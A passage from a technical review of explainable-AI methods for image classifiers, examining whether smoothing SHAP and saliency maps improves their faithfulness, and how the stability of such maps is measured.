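A pixel map can look clean because it is smooth, meaning neighbouring pixels have similar attributions, or because it is sparse, meaning a few pixels hold most of the total. These properties can conflict, since blurring a single bright pixel makes a map smoother but less sparse. Viewers tend to like both, but it is disputed whether either makes a map more faithful to what the network does.

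The score $f=3x_1-2x_2$, which depends on two neighbouring pixels, illustrates both sides of the question. In most parts of a photograph, neighbouring pixels have almost the same brightness, so the score nearly equals that brightness. If both pixels are white and the baseline is black, the SHAP shares are $(3,-2)$, and averaging them gives the cleaner map $(0.5,0.5)$.

Supporters of cleaning can argue that the second map describes the network better. The two large shares nearly always cancel, and if the two pixels always have the same value in the training images, any weights that add up to 1 would have fitted those images equally well. On this view, a speckled map consists largely of thousands of such accidents of training, and removing them shows what the network responds to.

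Opponents can answer that the weights really are 3 and −2. If a fine stripe makes the first pixel white and the second black, the score is 3, but the clean map predicts 0.5. A network may well use fine patterns that people hardly notice, and people who already know that an image shows a horse will like a tidy outline of it regardless of what the network used.

### Random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from trained networks before and after replacing the networks' weights with random ones. The weights hold everything a network has learned, so if the map of a bird looks the same after the replacement, it must come from the photograph, the network's architecture or the method, and it can't explain what the trained network learned about birds.

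They randomised the layers in turn, from output to input, and computed a new map at each stage. They also randomised each layer on its own. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set, though their accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially as the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which passes the gradient back through the network but sets negative values to zero, produced maps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. These maps strongly resembled the output of an edge detector. So a map can look clean and have almost nothing to do with what the network has learned. But noise smoothing does not cause this failure by itself, because the SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the labels were shuffled.

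With integrated gradients, the bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

Adebayo and colleagues mention SHAP but did not test it. The mixed result is still relevant, because Deep SHAP and expected gradients also multiply by the difference between the image and the baseline. Suppose a linear model with random weights of +1 or −1 scores a handwritten digit, and the baseline is black. The exact SHAP value of a pixel is $w_ix_i$, and its absolute value is $x_i$. If the software displays absolute values, the map therefore reproduces the digit exactly for every such model, even though the signs are unrelated between models.

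Blurring the signed shares over 100 white pixels would reduce them to about 0.1. If the software takes absolute values before blurring, the shares stay at 1, so the map shows a smooth, convincing digit even though the network has learned nothing.

Later studies did include SHAP. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that maps from DeepLIFT SHAP (a version of Deep SHAP) were sensitive to random weights, but cautions that results depend on how the randomisation is done. Teneggi and colleagues randomised all the weights of a small network they had trained on synthetic pictures. The maps from every method they compared, including Deep SHAP, expected gradients and PartitionExplainer, degraded completely. Both studies rely on example maps for SHAP. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to a vision transformer's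 own patch maps, which also changed a lot.

Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that turned the network's weights into a random pattern would pass easily. The test can rule out a cleaning method but can't show that the cleaned map is better than the speckled one.

### Removing pixels and training again

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid a problem with ordinary deletion tests, which give a network altered images unlike those it was trained on. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking found the informative pixels, the new network should classify images poorly. They tested 18 ways of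 ranking pixels on three photograph collections, training five ResNet-50 networks for each altered collection.

Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut the original network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. A network can therefore learn plenty from scattered pixels when it has nothing else, which partly supports the opponents of cleaning the maps. The result doesn't show whether a network trained on complete photographs uses such pixels.

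The single-estimate methods (the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averaged 15 noisy estimates, did worse than a single estimate despite the extra computation. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 estimates before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test SHAP.

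A small example shows what the variants change. Suppose two noisy copies of an image give the following slopes for two pixels.

| Pixel | Slopes | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks B first, and the other two rank A first. In general, for slopes $g$ measured on the noisy copies,

$$\mathbb E[g^2]=(\mathbb E[g])^2+\operatorname{Var}(g),$$

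so SmoothGrad-Squared is the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad. The variance is exactly what SmoothGrad averages away. VarGrad uses nothing else and still finds informative pixels, so the fluctuations can't be pure artefact. Squaring also discards the signs, which changes the ranking by itself, so the fluctuations may not account for the whole gain.

Papers define SmoothGrad-Squared differently. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) squares the average gradient instead of averaging the squared gradients, so its version gives pixel A zero and ranks pixels in the same order as the absolute value of SmoothGrad. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) adds variants that multiply by the pixel's brightness, which are closer to SHAP.

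Retraining may also underrate clean maps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), which ran the test with a small VGG network on CIFAR-100, points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. Removing the pixels that a clean map highlights in a picture of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise, whereas a speckled map leaves no such shape.

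A more basic problem with using ROAR to study one particular network is that it measures how well a new network can do without the removed pixels. If a horse's head and legs are equally informative and the original network used only the head, a new network trained without the head can learn to use the legs. Accuracy then stays high even though the map correctly marked the head as important. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the possibility of redundant pixels. Their results are good evidence against assuming that averaging improves a ranking, but weaker evidence about what an existing classifier uses.

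### Grids in which some pixels cannot matter

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele built a test with a partly known answer. They put four photographs in a two-by-two grid and used each method to explain the score for the class in one cell. The localisation score is the fraction of all positive attribution that falls in that cell, so a perfect map scores 1 and an even spread scores 0.25. They extended the test to deeper networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023).

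The grid comes in two main versions. In GridPG, the network processes the whole grid, so every cell can affect the score. In DiFull, each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own final classification step, so pixels in the other three cells cannot affect the score. Only DiFull provides ground truth, and only for those three cells. Neither version can show which pixels matter within the correct cell.

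On GridPG, integrated gradients and gradient times input gave speckled pixel maps, with positive attribution nearly as likely outside the right cell as inside it. Spatial blur improved integrated gradients on all the networks shown. On VGG19, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM when blurred with a window 257 pixels wide on a 448-by-448 grid. Blur also beat noise smoothing in most comparisons and took much less computation.

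On DiFull, where part of the correct map is known, the same methods had near-perfect scores before any blurring, because the gradient is zero for pixels with no connection to the output being explained. Blurring lowered their scores slightly by spreading attribution across the cell borders, although it had helped where the correct map was unknown. If the attribution filled its cell evenly, the widest blur would push roughly a fifth of it into the other cells. The real loss is smaller because objects are usually near the middle.

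Blurring still improves the GridPG score, and cancellation probably explains much of the gain. Suppose the positive shares in the right cell add up to 60 and the negative ones to −40, while each of the other three cells has 50 and −50. The localisation score counts only positive shares, so it is $60/210$, or 0.29. If blurring cancels the opposite signs within each cell, only the right cell keeps a positive total, 20, and the score becomes 1. The blurred map makes it much easier to see which photograph supplied the evidence, but a reader could get the same cell totals by adding up the shares in the speckled map.

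Rao and colleagues explain the benefit in a similar way. Many networks are piecewise linear, so they act like a linear formula near each image. Gradient times input then gives each pixel's exact contribution to that formula, and the contributions add up to the score, apart from constant terms called biases. If the network mostly combines nearby pixels, summing these contributions locally summarises what each area adds.

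As this explanation predicts, Rao and colleagues found that blurring did not systematically help gradient times input on ResNets. These networks use batch normalisation, which recentres the values passed between layers around zero. They argue that this effectively randomises the signs of the contributions and shifts the balance between positive and negative into the biases. When they added batch normalisation to a VGG network, blurring stopped helping gradient times input there too.

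Blurring improved integrated gradients even on the ResNets, possibly because the method's attributions are complete, so no contribution is left in the bias terms. SHAP values are also complete, so blurring might help them in this test too, but Rao and colleagues did not test SHAP.

They also measured whether a method did well on the same GridPG images as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores.

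| Method and network | No blur | 129-pixel blur | 257-pixel blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Agreement with Grad-CAM is doubtful evidence that a map is faithful. When two DiFull cells contained the same class, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the score. The tests also used convolutional networks from 2014 to 2016, and Rao and colleagues left vision transformers to later work.

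### Training a network to have smoother maps

One can also get cleaner maps by changing the network instead of the map. Erion and colleagues added a penalty on the differences between neighbouring shares to the usual training objective:

$$\Omega=\sum_{i,j}|\phi_{i+1,j}-\phi_{i,j}|+|\phi_{i,j+1}-\phi_{i,j}|.$$

This is the map's total variation. They computed the shares with expected gradients during training. A single random draw per image was enough because the errors averaged out over many training steps.

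The two-pixel score shows how such a penalty can improve behaviour. For two white pixels, the original score has shares $(3,-2)$ and a penalty of 5, while the alternative score $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ has shares $(0.5,0.5)$ and a penalty of 0. The two scores are equal whenever the pixels match. But if each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the original score has a standard deviation of about $3.6\sigma$, compared with about $0.7\sigma$ for the alternative.

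Erion and colleagues found the same kind of benefit in real networks. Their penalised VGG16 had visibly smoother maps on CIFAR-10 photographs and was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary network when the images were very noisy. On clean images, its accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. When the loss of accuracy was limited to one percentage point, the gain in robustness was modest.

The improvement under noise is important because it doesn't depend on the maps. The penalty changed how the network behaves, and the smoother map describes the new behaviour without any later cleaning. But it doesn't describe the original network, so someone who has to explain a classifier already in use can't replace its map with one from a smoother classifier.

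In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra block that blurs the network's internal grids of activity. In adversarial training, the network learns from images with small changes chosen to mislead it. The block adds the blurred signal to the original one, so the network can still use fine detail. This blur is part of the classifier, whereas spatial blurring is applied to a finished map.

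The study used the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and it lists SHAP as an open question. The table gives its results for integrated gradients in the order ordinary / adversarial / adversarial with blurring.

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 |
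| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three data sets. It also improved input-side stability, which is how similar the maps look after adding noise that leaves the predicted class unchanged, and internal blurring improved this further. But relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's raw scores, got worse. Internal blurring recovered only part of that loss, so the ordinary network still has the best value in all three columns. (The paper's comparison of blur types gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for the blurred network on CIFAR-10, which would put it slightly ahead. On ImageNette, a plain averaging filter reached 5.03, clearly better than the ordinary network.)

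Bhusal and colleagues conclude that internal blurring preserves faithfulness. Their results on ROAD, a deletion test in which higher scores are better, mostly support this. For integrated gradients, adding the blur to adversarially trained networks left the score at 0.49 on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.40 to 0.38 on ImageNette and from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary networks scored 0.42 on CIFAR-10, 0.33 on ImageNette and 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST. Comparing the two kinds of network is harder, because ROAD measures how quickly accuracy falls as pixels are removed. A network whose accuracy falls quickly whichever pixels are removed could get a higher score from an equally good map, so each network needs a control in which pixels are removed in random order.

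### What people make of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate, from 1 to 5, whether plain-gradient maps from the three networks gave enough information to understand the decision. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average rating was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarial one and 3.33 for the one with internal blurring. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% chose the maps from the network with internal blurring as the easiest to understand. Students described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy.

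The ratings for trust in the classification rose in the same order, from 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14. Yet on both data sets the ordinary network was about ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. The students weren't necessarily wrong, since each rating concerned one image and the other two networks resist deliberate attacks much better. But, as critics of tidy maps fear, the cleaner maps led students to put more trust in networks that make more mistakes on ordinary images.

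*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) measured whether explanations helped people make better decisions. It used eight versions of Shapley values that differed in how they replaced missing features, but applied them to tables of financial, health and census data rather than images. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases, some with no explanation for comparison.

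None of the eight versions reliably improved the participants' accuracy. Several increased their confidence. Conditional replacement had the largest effect, raising the odds of higher confidence to 1.58 times those without an explanation. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that people find short explanations easier to use. None of the standard measures, including deletion and insertion scores, was positively associated with perceived clarity or confidence.

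The version with the sparsest explanations and the best insertion score replaced missing features with values from cases with particular model outputs. Participants found its explanations confusing. They also found the zero baseline confusing, which had the best average deletion score, though its lead was well within the uncertainty. The version that drew each missing feature independently from the data had middling scores on these tests, but participants found its explanations the clearest.

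Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that results for images may differ. A fraud analyst reads a bar chart of named features such as income, and leaving one out may hide a useful fact. Someone viewing a pixel map has to find a shape among thousands of unnamed values, so removing clutter could help more. The warning about confidence probably applies better to images, because a picture can persuade people as easily as a chart can.

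### An experiment for SHAP

Settling the question for SHAP would take an experiment in two parts. The first part needs a network whose exact SHAP map is known. For grey photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, one could build such a network by dividing 1,000 of the 1,024 pixels into 100 groups of ten, giving each group its own small neural network, and adding their outputs to get the class score. The SHAP map of a sum is the sum of the maps, so one can compute each group's map separately. That takes $100\times2^{10}=102{,}400$ small calculations per background image, which is easy on an ordinary computer.

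The test would require training two versions of the network, one whose groups are compact patches and one whose groups are scattered over the image. For each version, one would compute maps with Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP and expected gradients, with and without noise smoothing and spatial blur, and measure their distance from the exact map at several sample sizes. If cleaning helps only with few samples, it is removing sampling error, which more samples would also remove. If it still helps Deep SHAP or expected gradients with the largest samples, it is correcting an error in the method. If it helps with compact groups and harms with scattered ones, cleaning a map is justified only when one knows which kind of network produced it.

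The second part would test ordinary networks, ideally a convolutional network with batch normalisation, one without it and a current vision transformer. The test would compute an unsmoothed SHAP map with as many samples as possible and divide the photograph into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. In each block, the 32 pixels with the highest shares would go in set $H$ and the other 32 in set $L$. A wide blur gives the two halves of a block almost equal shares, so $H$ and $L$ should matter about equally if the blurred map is faithful. If the unsmoothed map is faithful, $H$ should matter much more.

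We can test which prediction is right by showing the network only $H$ and then only $L$, filling the gaps from background images not used to compute the map. If we treat $H$ and $L$ as the only two players, the difference between their Shapley values is exactly $v(H)-v(L)$. A large positive difference would mean that the speckle reflects real differences between neighbouring pixels, while a difference near zero would mean that the blurred map loses little. Since SHAP shares also depend on brightness, a control should divide the same photograph using the map of a network with random weights. Repeating the test with a different filler would show whether the result depends on that choice.

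The same photographs could test whether cleaning the maps helps people. Researchers could show some viewers the speckled map and others the blurred one, then ask which of two altered photographs will get the lower score from the classifier. Counting correct answers would measure understanding better than asking viewers whether they like or trust the map. If the speckle reflects the classifier's behavior but viewers predict better with the blurred map, researchers should show people the blurred map and keep the unsmoothed one for analysis.

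## How stable the maps are, and how stability is tested

If someone computes a pixel map twice for the same classifier and photograph and gets two different maps, the difference comes from random choices in the computation. If the photograph changes slightly, a different map may reflect a real change in what the classifier uses. A stability test therefore has to vary only the factor it is testing.

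### Sampling error

GradientExplainer, the SHAP library's version of expected gradients, averages 200 random draws by default. If the draws for one pixel have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07. Halving the standard error takes 800 draws.

An error of 0.07 per pixel can produce bright specks by chance, because a map has so many pixels. If all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph have an exact share of zero, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the brightest pixel on the map will typically show a share of about 0.3. On the next run, a different pixel will be the brightest. Isolated bright specks therefore deserve the most suspicion.

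How alike two runs look depends on the size of the errors relative to the real differences between pixels. If the exact shares have a standard deviation of $\tau$ across the image and the errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the correlation between two maps from different seeds is about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

When the variance of the sampling error equals the variance of the exact SHAP values across pixels, maps from two random seeds have a correlation of 0.5. With four times as many draws the correlation rises to 0.8, and with sixteen times as many to 0.94. Each map correlates more strongly with the exact map than with the other seed's map, because the exact map has no sampling error. When the correlation between seeds is 0.5, each map's correlation with the exact map is about 0.71.

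Fixing the random seed makes a map repeatable but not more accurate. SHAP's documentation does not define the variances that GradientExplainer can return, so users should check whether they are getting the variance of a single draw or of the average. With 200 draws, the first is 200 times the second.

### How large a background has to be

The background is usually a random sample, such as 100 training images. A different 100 images would give a different map, and taking more draws from the first 100 would not remove the difference. This is the only source of randomness in Deep SHAP, which returns the same map every time for a given background.

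Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured the effect of background size using tabular data from intensive care. They trained a small network to predict deaths from 21 measurements per patient, then used Deep SHAP to explain its predictions for 13,476 patients. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 patients, they drew 100 random backgrounds and repeated the whole calculation with each. The table gives some of their results, with the variances of the absolute shares summed over all the patients.

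| Measure | 100 in background | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shares for age | 153.31 | 22.16 | 11.21 |
| Variance for systolic blood pressure | 271.31 | 44.27 | 24.13 |
| Variance for heart rate | 26.71 | 8.85 | 5.20 |
| Agreement on the order of variables (BLEU) | 0.432 | 0.557 | 0.644 |
| Agreement on each quarter's members (Jaccard) | 0.868 | 0.904 | 0.924 |

Averaging over ten times as many independent patients should cut the variance to about a tenth. This held only roughly, with reductions ranging from a factor of 5 for heart rate to a factor of 23 for sodium. The ratios between variances are safer to use than their absolute sizes, because exact Shapley values of a probability could not vary this much with 100 background patients. Their variance would be at most 0.01 per patient, or about 135 in total. Deep SHAP's approximation may explain the excess, since its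 attributions can exceed the limits on exact Shapley values.

Both agreement scores compare two rankings of the 21 variables, split into quarters. The Jaccard score checks whether each quarter contains the same variables, in any order. The BLEU score, which Yuan and colleagues borrowed from machine translation, is the fourth root of the share of adjacent pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings. Taking the root raises the scores, so a quarter that keeps only one pair in four still scores 0.71. An average of 0.644 with 1,000 patients therefore means the exact order still changed a great deal. The most and least important variables kept their positions better than those in the middle.

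A larger background set reduces variance for images as it does for clinical data, because SHAP values are averages over that set. The recommended sizes don't carry over, since the variance for a pixel depends on how much its attribution differs from one background image to the next, which could be much more or much less than for a patient's blood pressure. Exact rankings should be less stable for pixels than for clinical variables, because thousands of pixels have nearly equal attributions.

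The mix of classes also varies by chance. A random sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains ten horses on average, but the number typically ranges from four to sixteen. A sample of 100 ImageNet images leaves out at least 900 of the 1,000 classes. Taking the same number of images from every class removes this source of variation, if the background is large enough to include every class.

Yuan and colleagues recommend a background as large as the computing budget allows. With expected gradients, a larger background need not take any more computation, because each draw uses only one background image. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single draw, $\sigma_b^2$ the part of it due to the choice of background image, $m$ the number of images in the background and $K$ the number of draws. Then the variance of a pixel's share over new backgrounds and new seeds is about

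$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, $\sigma_b^2=0.5$, 100 images and 200 draws, each variance term is 0.005, and the standard deviation is 0.10. Quadrupling the draws reduces the standard deviation only to 0.079. Taking the 200 draws from 10,000 images instead reduces it to 0.071 with no extra gradient calculations, though the images have to fit in memory.

### Crossing seeds with backgrounds

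A simple experiment can show whether the choice of background or the random seed changes the maps more for a particular classifier. It uses ten separate backgrounds of 100 images, drawn from the same collection, and runs each with ten seeds while keeping the photograph and all other settings fixed, which gives 100 maps.

For each pixel or region, compute the variance among the ten seeds within each background and average the ten results. This is the sampling variance. Then average the ten maps for each background and compute the variance of those averages. The averages still contain a tenth of the sampling variance, so

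$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{background}}=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\text{averages}\bigr)-\tfrac{1}{10}\,\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}.$$

If the variance across seeds is 0.005 and the variance of the averages is 0.0055, the background variance is also 0.005, as in the example above. More draws would then remove at most half of the total variance.

Ten backgrounds give a rough estimate of the background variance at any one pixel, with an error of nearly 50%, so pooling the results over many pixels and photographs is better. Repeating the experiment with 1,000 images per background should reduce that variance to about a tenth of its value. A background of only horses does not belong in this experiment, because the map would then be based on a different comparison.

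### Four measures of change

To test how a map responds to a slightly altered image, one needs a measure of how much the map changed. Write $\phi(x)$ for the map of image $x$. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change that any alteration up to a chosen size $r$ can cause:

$$\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(y)-\phi(x)\rVert.$$

A Lipschitz ratio divides the change in the map by the change in the image:

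$$\frac{\lVert\phi(y)-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert y-x\rVert}.$$

Testers usually take the largest ratio over many altered images $y$. In the two-pixel example from the beginning, turning pixel 1 white changed the map from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.5,0.5)$, which gives a ratio of 0.71.

Testers can't try every possible alteration of a photograph, so they try some random ones and keep the worst result. This gives only a lower limit on the worst case, and a deliberate search for a damaging alteration will usually find a worse one. Both measures also double if the shares double, so anyone comparing methods or classifiers has to bring the maps to the same scale first.

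Sampling error distorts the ratio badly when the alteration is small. If two runs on the same image give maps that are 0.1 apart, an alteration of size 0.001 that has no real effect will produce a ratio of about 100.

Rank correlation uses only the order of the shares. With $n$ pixels and no ties, if $d_i$ is the change in the rank of pixel $i$, Spearman's version is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

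It equals 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. The next table starts from a four-pixel map, $(0.60,\,0.02,\,0.01,\,0.00)$, and shows what this measure can miss.

| Change to the map | New map | Distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak pixels trade places | (0.60, 0.00, 0.01, 0.02) | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Every share doubles | (1.20, 0.04, 0.02, 0.00) | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| The large share moves to the next pixel | (0.02, 0.60, 0.01, 0.00) | 0.82 | 0.8 |

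The first change has the lowest rank correlation, even though a reader would hardly notice it. The third would matter most to anyone looking for the important pixel, but its correlation is still 0.8. On a photograph, thousands of weak pixels may similarly dominate the rank correlation.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two maps $a$ and $b$ as pictures, one small window at a time:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

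Here $\mu$ is the average share in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score is 1 for identical maps, and testers average it over all windows. SSIM comes closer to what a viewer sees, but it depends on the window size and on how the software scaled the maps for display.

### How fast a SHAP map can change with the image

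*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves limits on how much such maps can change. The proofs assume that the classifier's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two images.

With a baseline or marginal replacement, the proof is short. Take two images $x$ and $x'$ and keep the same set of pixels in both. The replacements are identical, so the composites differ only in the kept pixels, and their scores differ by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$. The Shapley formula averages differences between two such values, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. Each of the two can change by that amount, so the share of one pixel can change by at most twice as much. Over $d$ pixels, the length of the combined change is therefore

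$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The factor $2\sqrt d$ is 448 for a 224-by-224 photograph and 28 for the same photograph cut into 196 patches. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for regions, but this does not prove that region maps are steadier by the same factor.

The limit is very loose. For a linear score and a fixed baseline or background, the map can't change by more than $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, so the theorem overstates the worst case by a factor of 448. If the score is a probability, each share lies between −1 and 1 and no map can change by more than $2\sqrt d$, so the theorem gives no information once $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$ reaches 1. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are conservative because they rely on the steepest change in the score anywhere.

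Conditional replacement has a weaker guarantee, because a change in the kept pixels also changes what counts as a probable replacement. A faint whisker may be enough to make the generator fill the gap with a cat instead of a fox. If the score never exceeds $B$ in size, $L$ in the formula becomes

$$L+2BM,$$

where $M$ limits how fast the distribution of replacements can change as the kept pixels change. If the pixels are independent, $M$ is 0. For two pixels with a Gaussian distribution, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, Lin and colleagues' formula gives 0.58. At a correlation of 0.99 it gives about 5, and at 1 it is infinite. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly equal, so for them the guarantee may be close to worthless.

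In an experiment with four synthetic features, two of them perfectly correlated, the shares changed more with conditional replacement than with the other two kinds of replacement, but the change was far from infinite.

These limits apply to exact Shapley values, which expected gradients and Deep SHAP only approximate. They are also a different kind of limit from Smoothed SHAP's Lipschitz bound, which tightens as the bandwidth grows, no matter how steep the classifier is.

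### Changes to the model

If the classifier changes and the image stays the same, the order is reversed, and conditional replacement can have the tighter bound. Lin and colleagues prove that the map changes by at most $2\sqrt d$ times the largest difference between the old and new scores. That largest difference is taken over all possible images, including unrealistic composites, for baseline or marginal replacement, but only over realistic images for conditional replacement.

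This result fits the earlier classifiers $f=x_2$ and $g=1-x_1$, which had identical conditional maps but different marginal ones. Lin and colleagues found the same with two models that each put a large weight on a different one of two identical features. The advantage of conditional replacement shrank as they reduced the correlation between the features.

Conditional replacement therefore makes it harder to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature by changing only the model's scores on composites. Its drawback, as described earlier, is that it can also hide real differences between networks.

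### Weight decay, and a problem with the measurement

Because the limit for altered images depends on $L$, a network whose score changes less sharply with the image should have steadier maps. Lin and colleagues tested this by training networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes of ImageNet), computed Shapley values for square patches of 100 test images from each dataset, and added random noise to the images. For images they used only fixed baselines, because marginal and conditional replacement take too much computation.

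On all three datasets, networks trained with more weight decay produced maps that changed less. Accuracy barely fell on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but heavy weight decay lowered it on ImageNette.

However, in the CIFAR-10 plots, the Shapley maps changed by about 0.1 at every noise level, although the noise increased twentyfold. The change in maps from occlusion (hiding one patch at a time), which needs no random sampling, also grew about twentyfold. The most likely explanation is that most of the measured change in the Shapley maps was sampling error, and that an unaltered image would have shown nearly the same instability. Weight decay may still have helped, but partly by making the scores of random composites less variable, which also reduces sampling error.

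Sampling error in SHAP estimates can be mistaken for sensitivity to changes in the image, but this is easy to avoid. Using the same random subsets for the original and altered images cancels most of the sampling error in the comparison when the images are similar. A stability test should also run the method twice on the original image with different subsets and report the difference between those two maps alongside the differences for altered images. If an altered image's map differs from the original's by no more than this, the test provides no evidence of sensitivity to the alteration.

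### Settings of the explanation method

Patch size and the number of superpixels can also change a map. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen varied such settings on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using two ordinary networks and two adversarially trained ones. They tested LIME, which resembles Kernel SHAP on superpixels, but not SHAP itself.

LIME's maps changed when only the random seed changed. Varying the number of superpixels, however, produced a standard deviation in the insertion score 130.5 times as large as varying the seed did. Testing only the seed therefore seems unwise for region-based SHAP.

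Small changes in a map can also have a large effect on its evaluation. In the sliding-patch method, changing the patch width by one pixel left the maps almost identical (SSIM near 1), but the localisation error for the ordinary networks varied by about 10% of its average. This is probably because a box around the strongest area can change abruptly when a few values cross a threshold.

The right patch size also depends on the object's size. When a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map because hiding a small part of the ball barely affected the score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches made the highlighted area bigger than the ball. A patch size can therefore give very repeatable maps for both pictures and still be wrong for one of them.

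The adversarially trained networks gave more consistent maps with the gradient-based methods, but not reliably with LIME or the sliding patch. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these networks are robust to changes in individual pixels but not to the removal of whole patches. By the same reasoning, adversarial training might not make SHAP maps computed on regions much more consistent.

They also found that smoothing can make the maps of different networks look alike. As they increased the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad, its map for an ordinary ResNet became more similar to the plain gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet, and the average SSIM rose by a factor of up to 1.4. They consider this similarity misleading. However, the two networks gave the same answer for each photograph and may have used some of the same pixels, an overlap that noise in the ordinary ResNet's plain gradient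 had hidden. The similarity alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### A measurement on chest X-rays

Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero (2026), in *On the explainability of max-plus neural networks*, measured SHAP's stability directly on 28-by-28-pixel X-rays that may show pneumonia. They compared an ordinary small network with a max-plus network, which takes maxima and minima of sums instead of adding up weighted inputs. "Fidelity" in the table is the average probability of the prediction as the highest-ranked pixels turn grey. The researchers regard a value near 0.5 as good and one near 0.8 as meaningless.

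| Method | Stability, ordinary network | Stability, max-plus network | Fidelity, ordinary network | Fidelity, max-plus network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2.64 | 2.04 | 0.504 | 0.559 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.51 | 1.63 | 0.402 | 0.736 |
| Pixel fragility, the study's own method | – | 1.64 | – | 0.540 |

Enaieh and colleagues took their stability measure from an earlier study and do not define it. They say all the values lie between 1 and 2, but both SHAP values fall outside that range. If the measure is the change in the map divided by the change in the image, lower values are better and SHAP was the least stable method on both networks. They also do not report SHAP's background or number of samples, so sampling error could account for some of the difference.

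On the max-plus network, integrated gradients had the best stability value, assuming lower is better, but by far the worst fidelity. Its map concentrated on a handful of pixels because only a few at a time affect the network's slope. SHAP's map was less stable but did much better on the deletion test.

### Distractors

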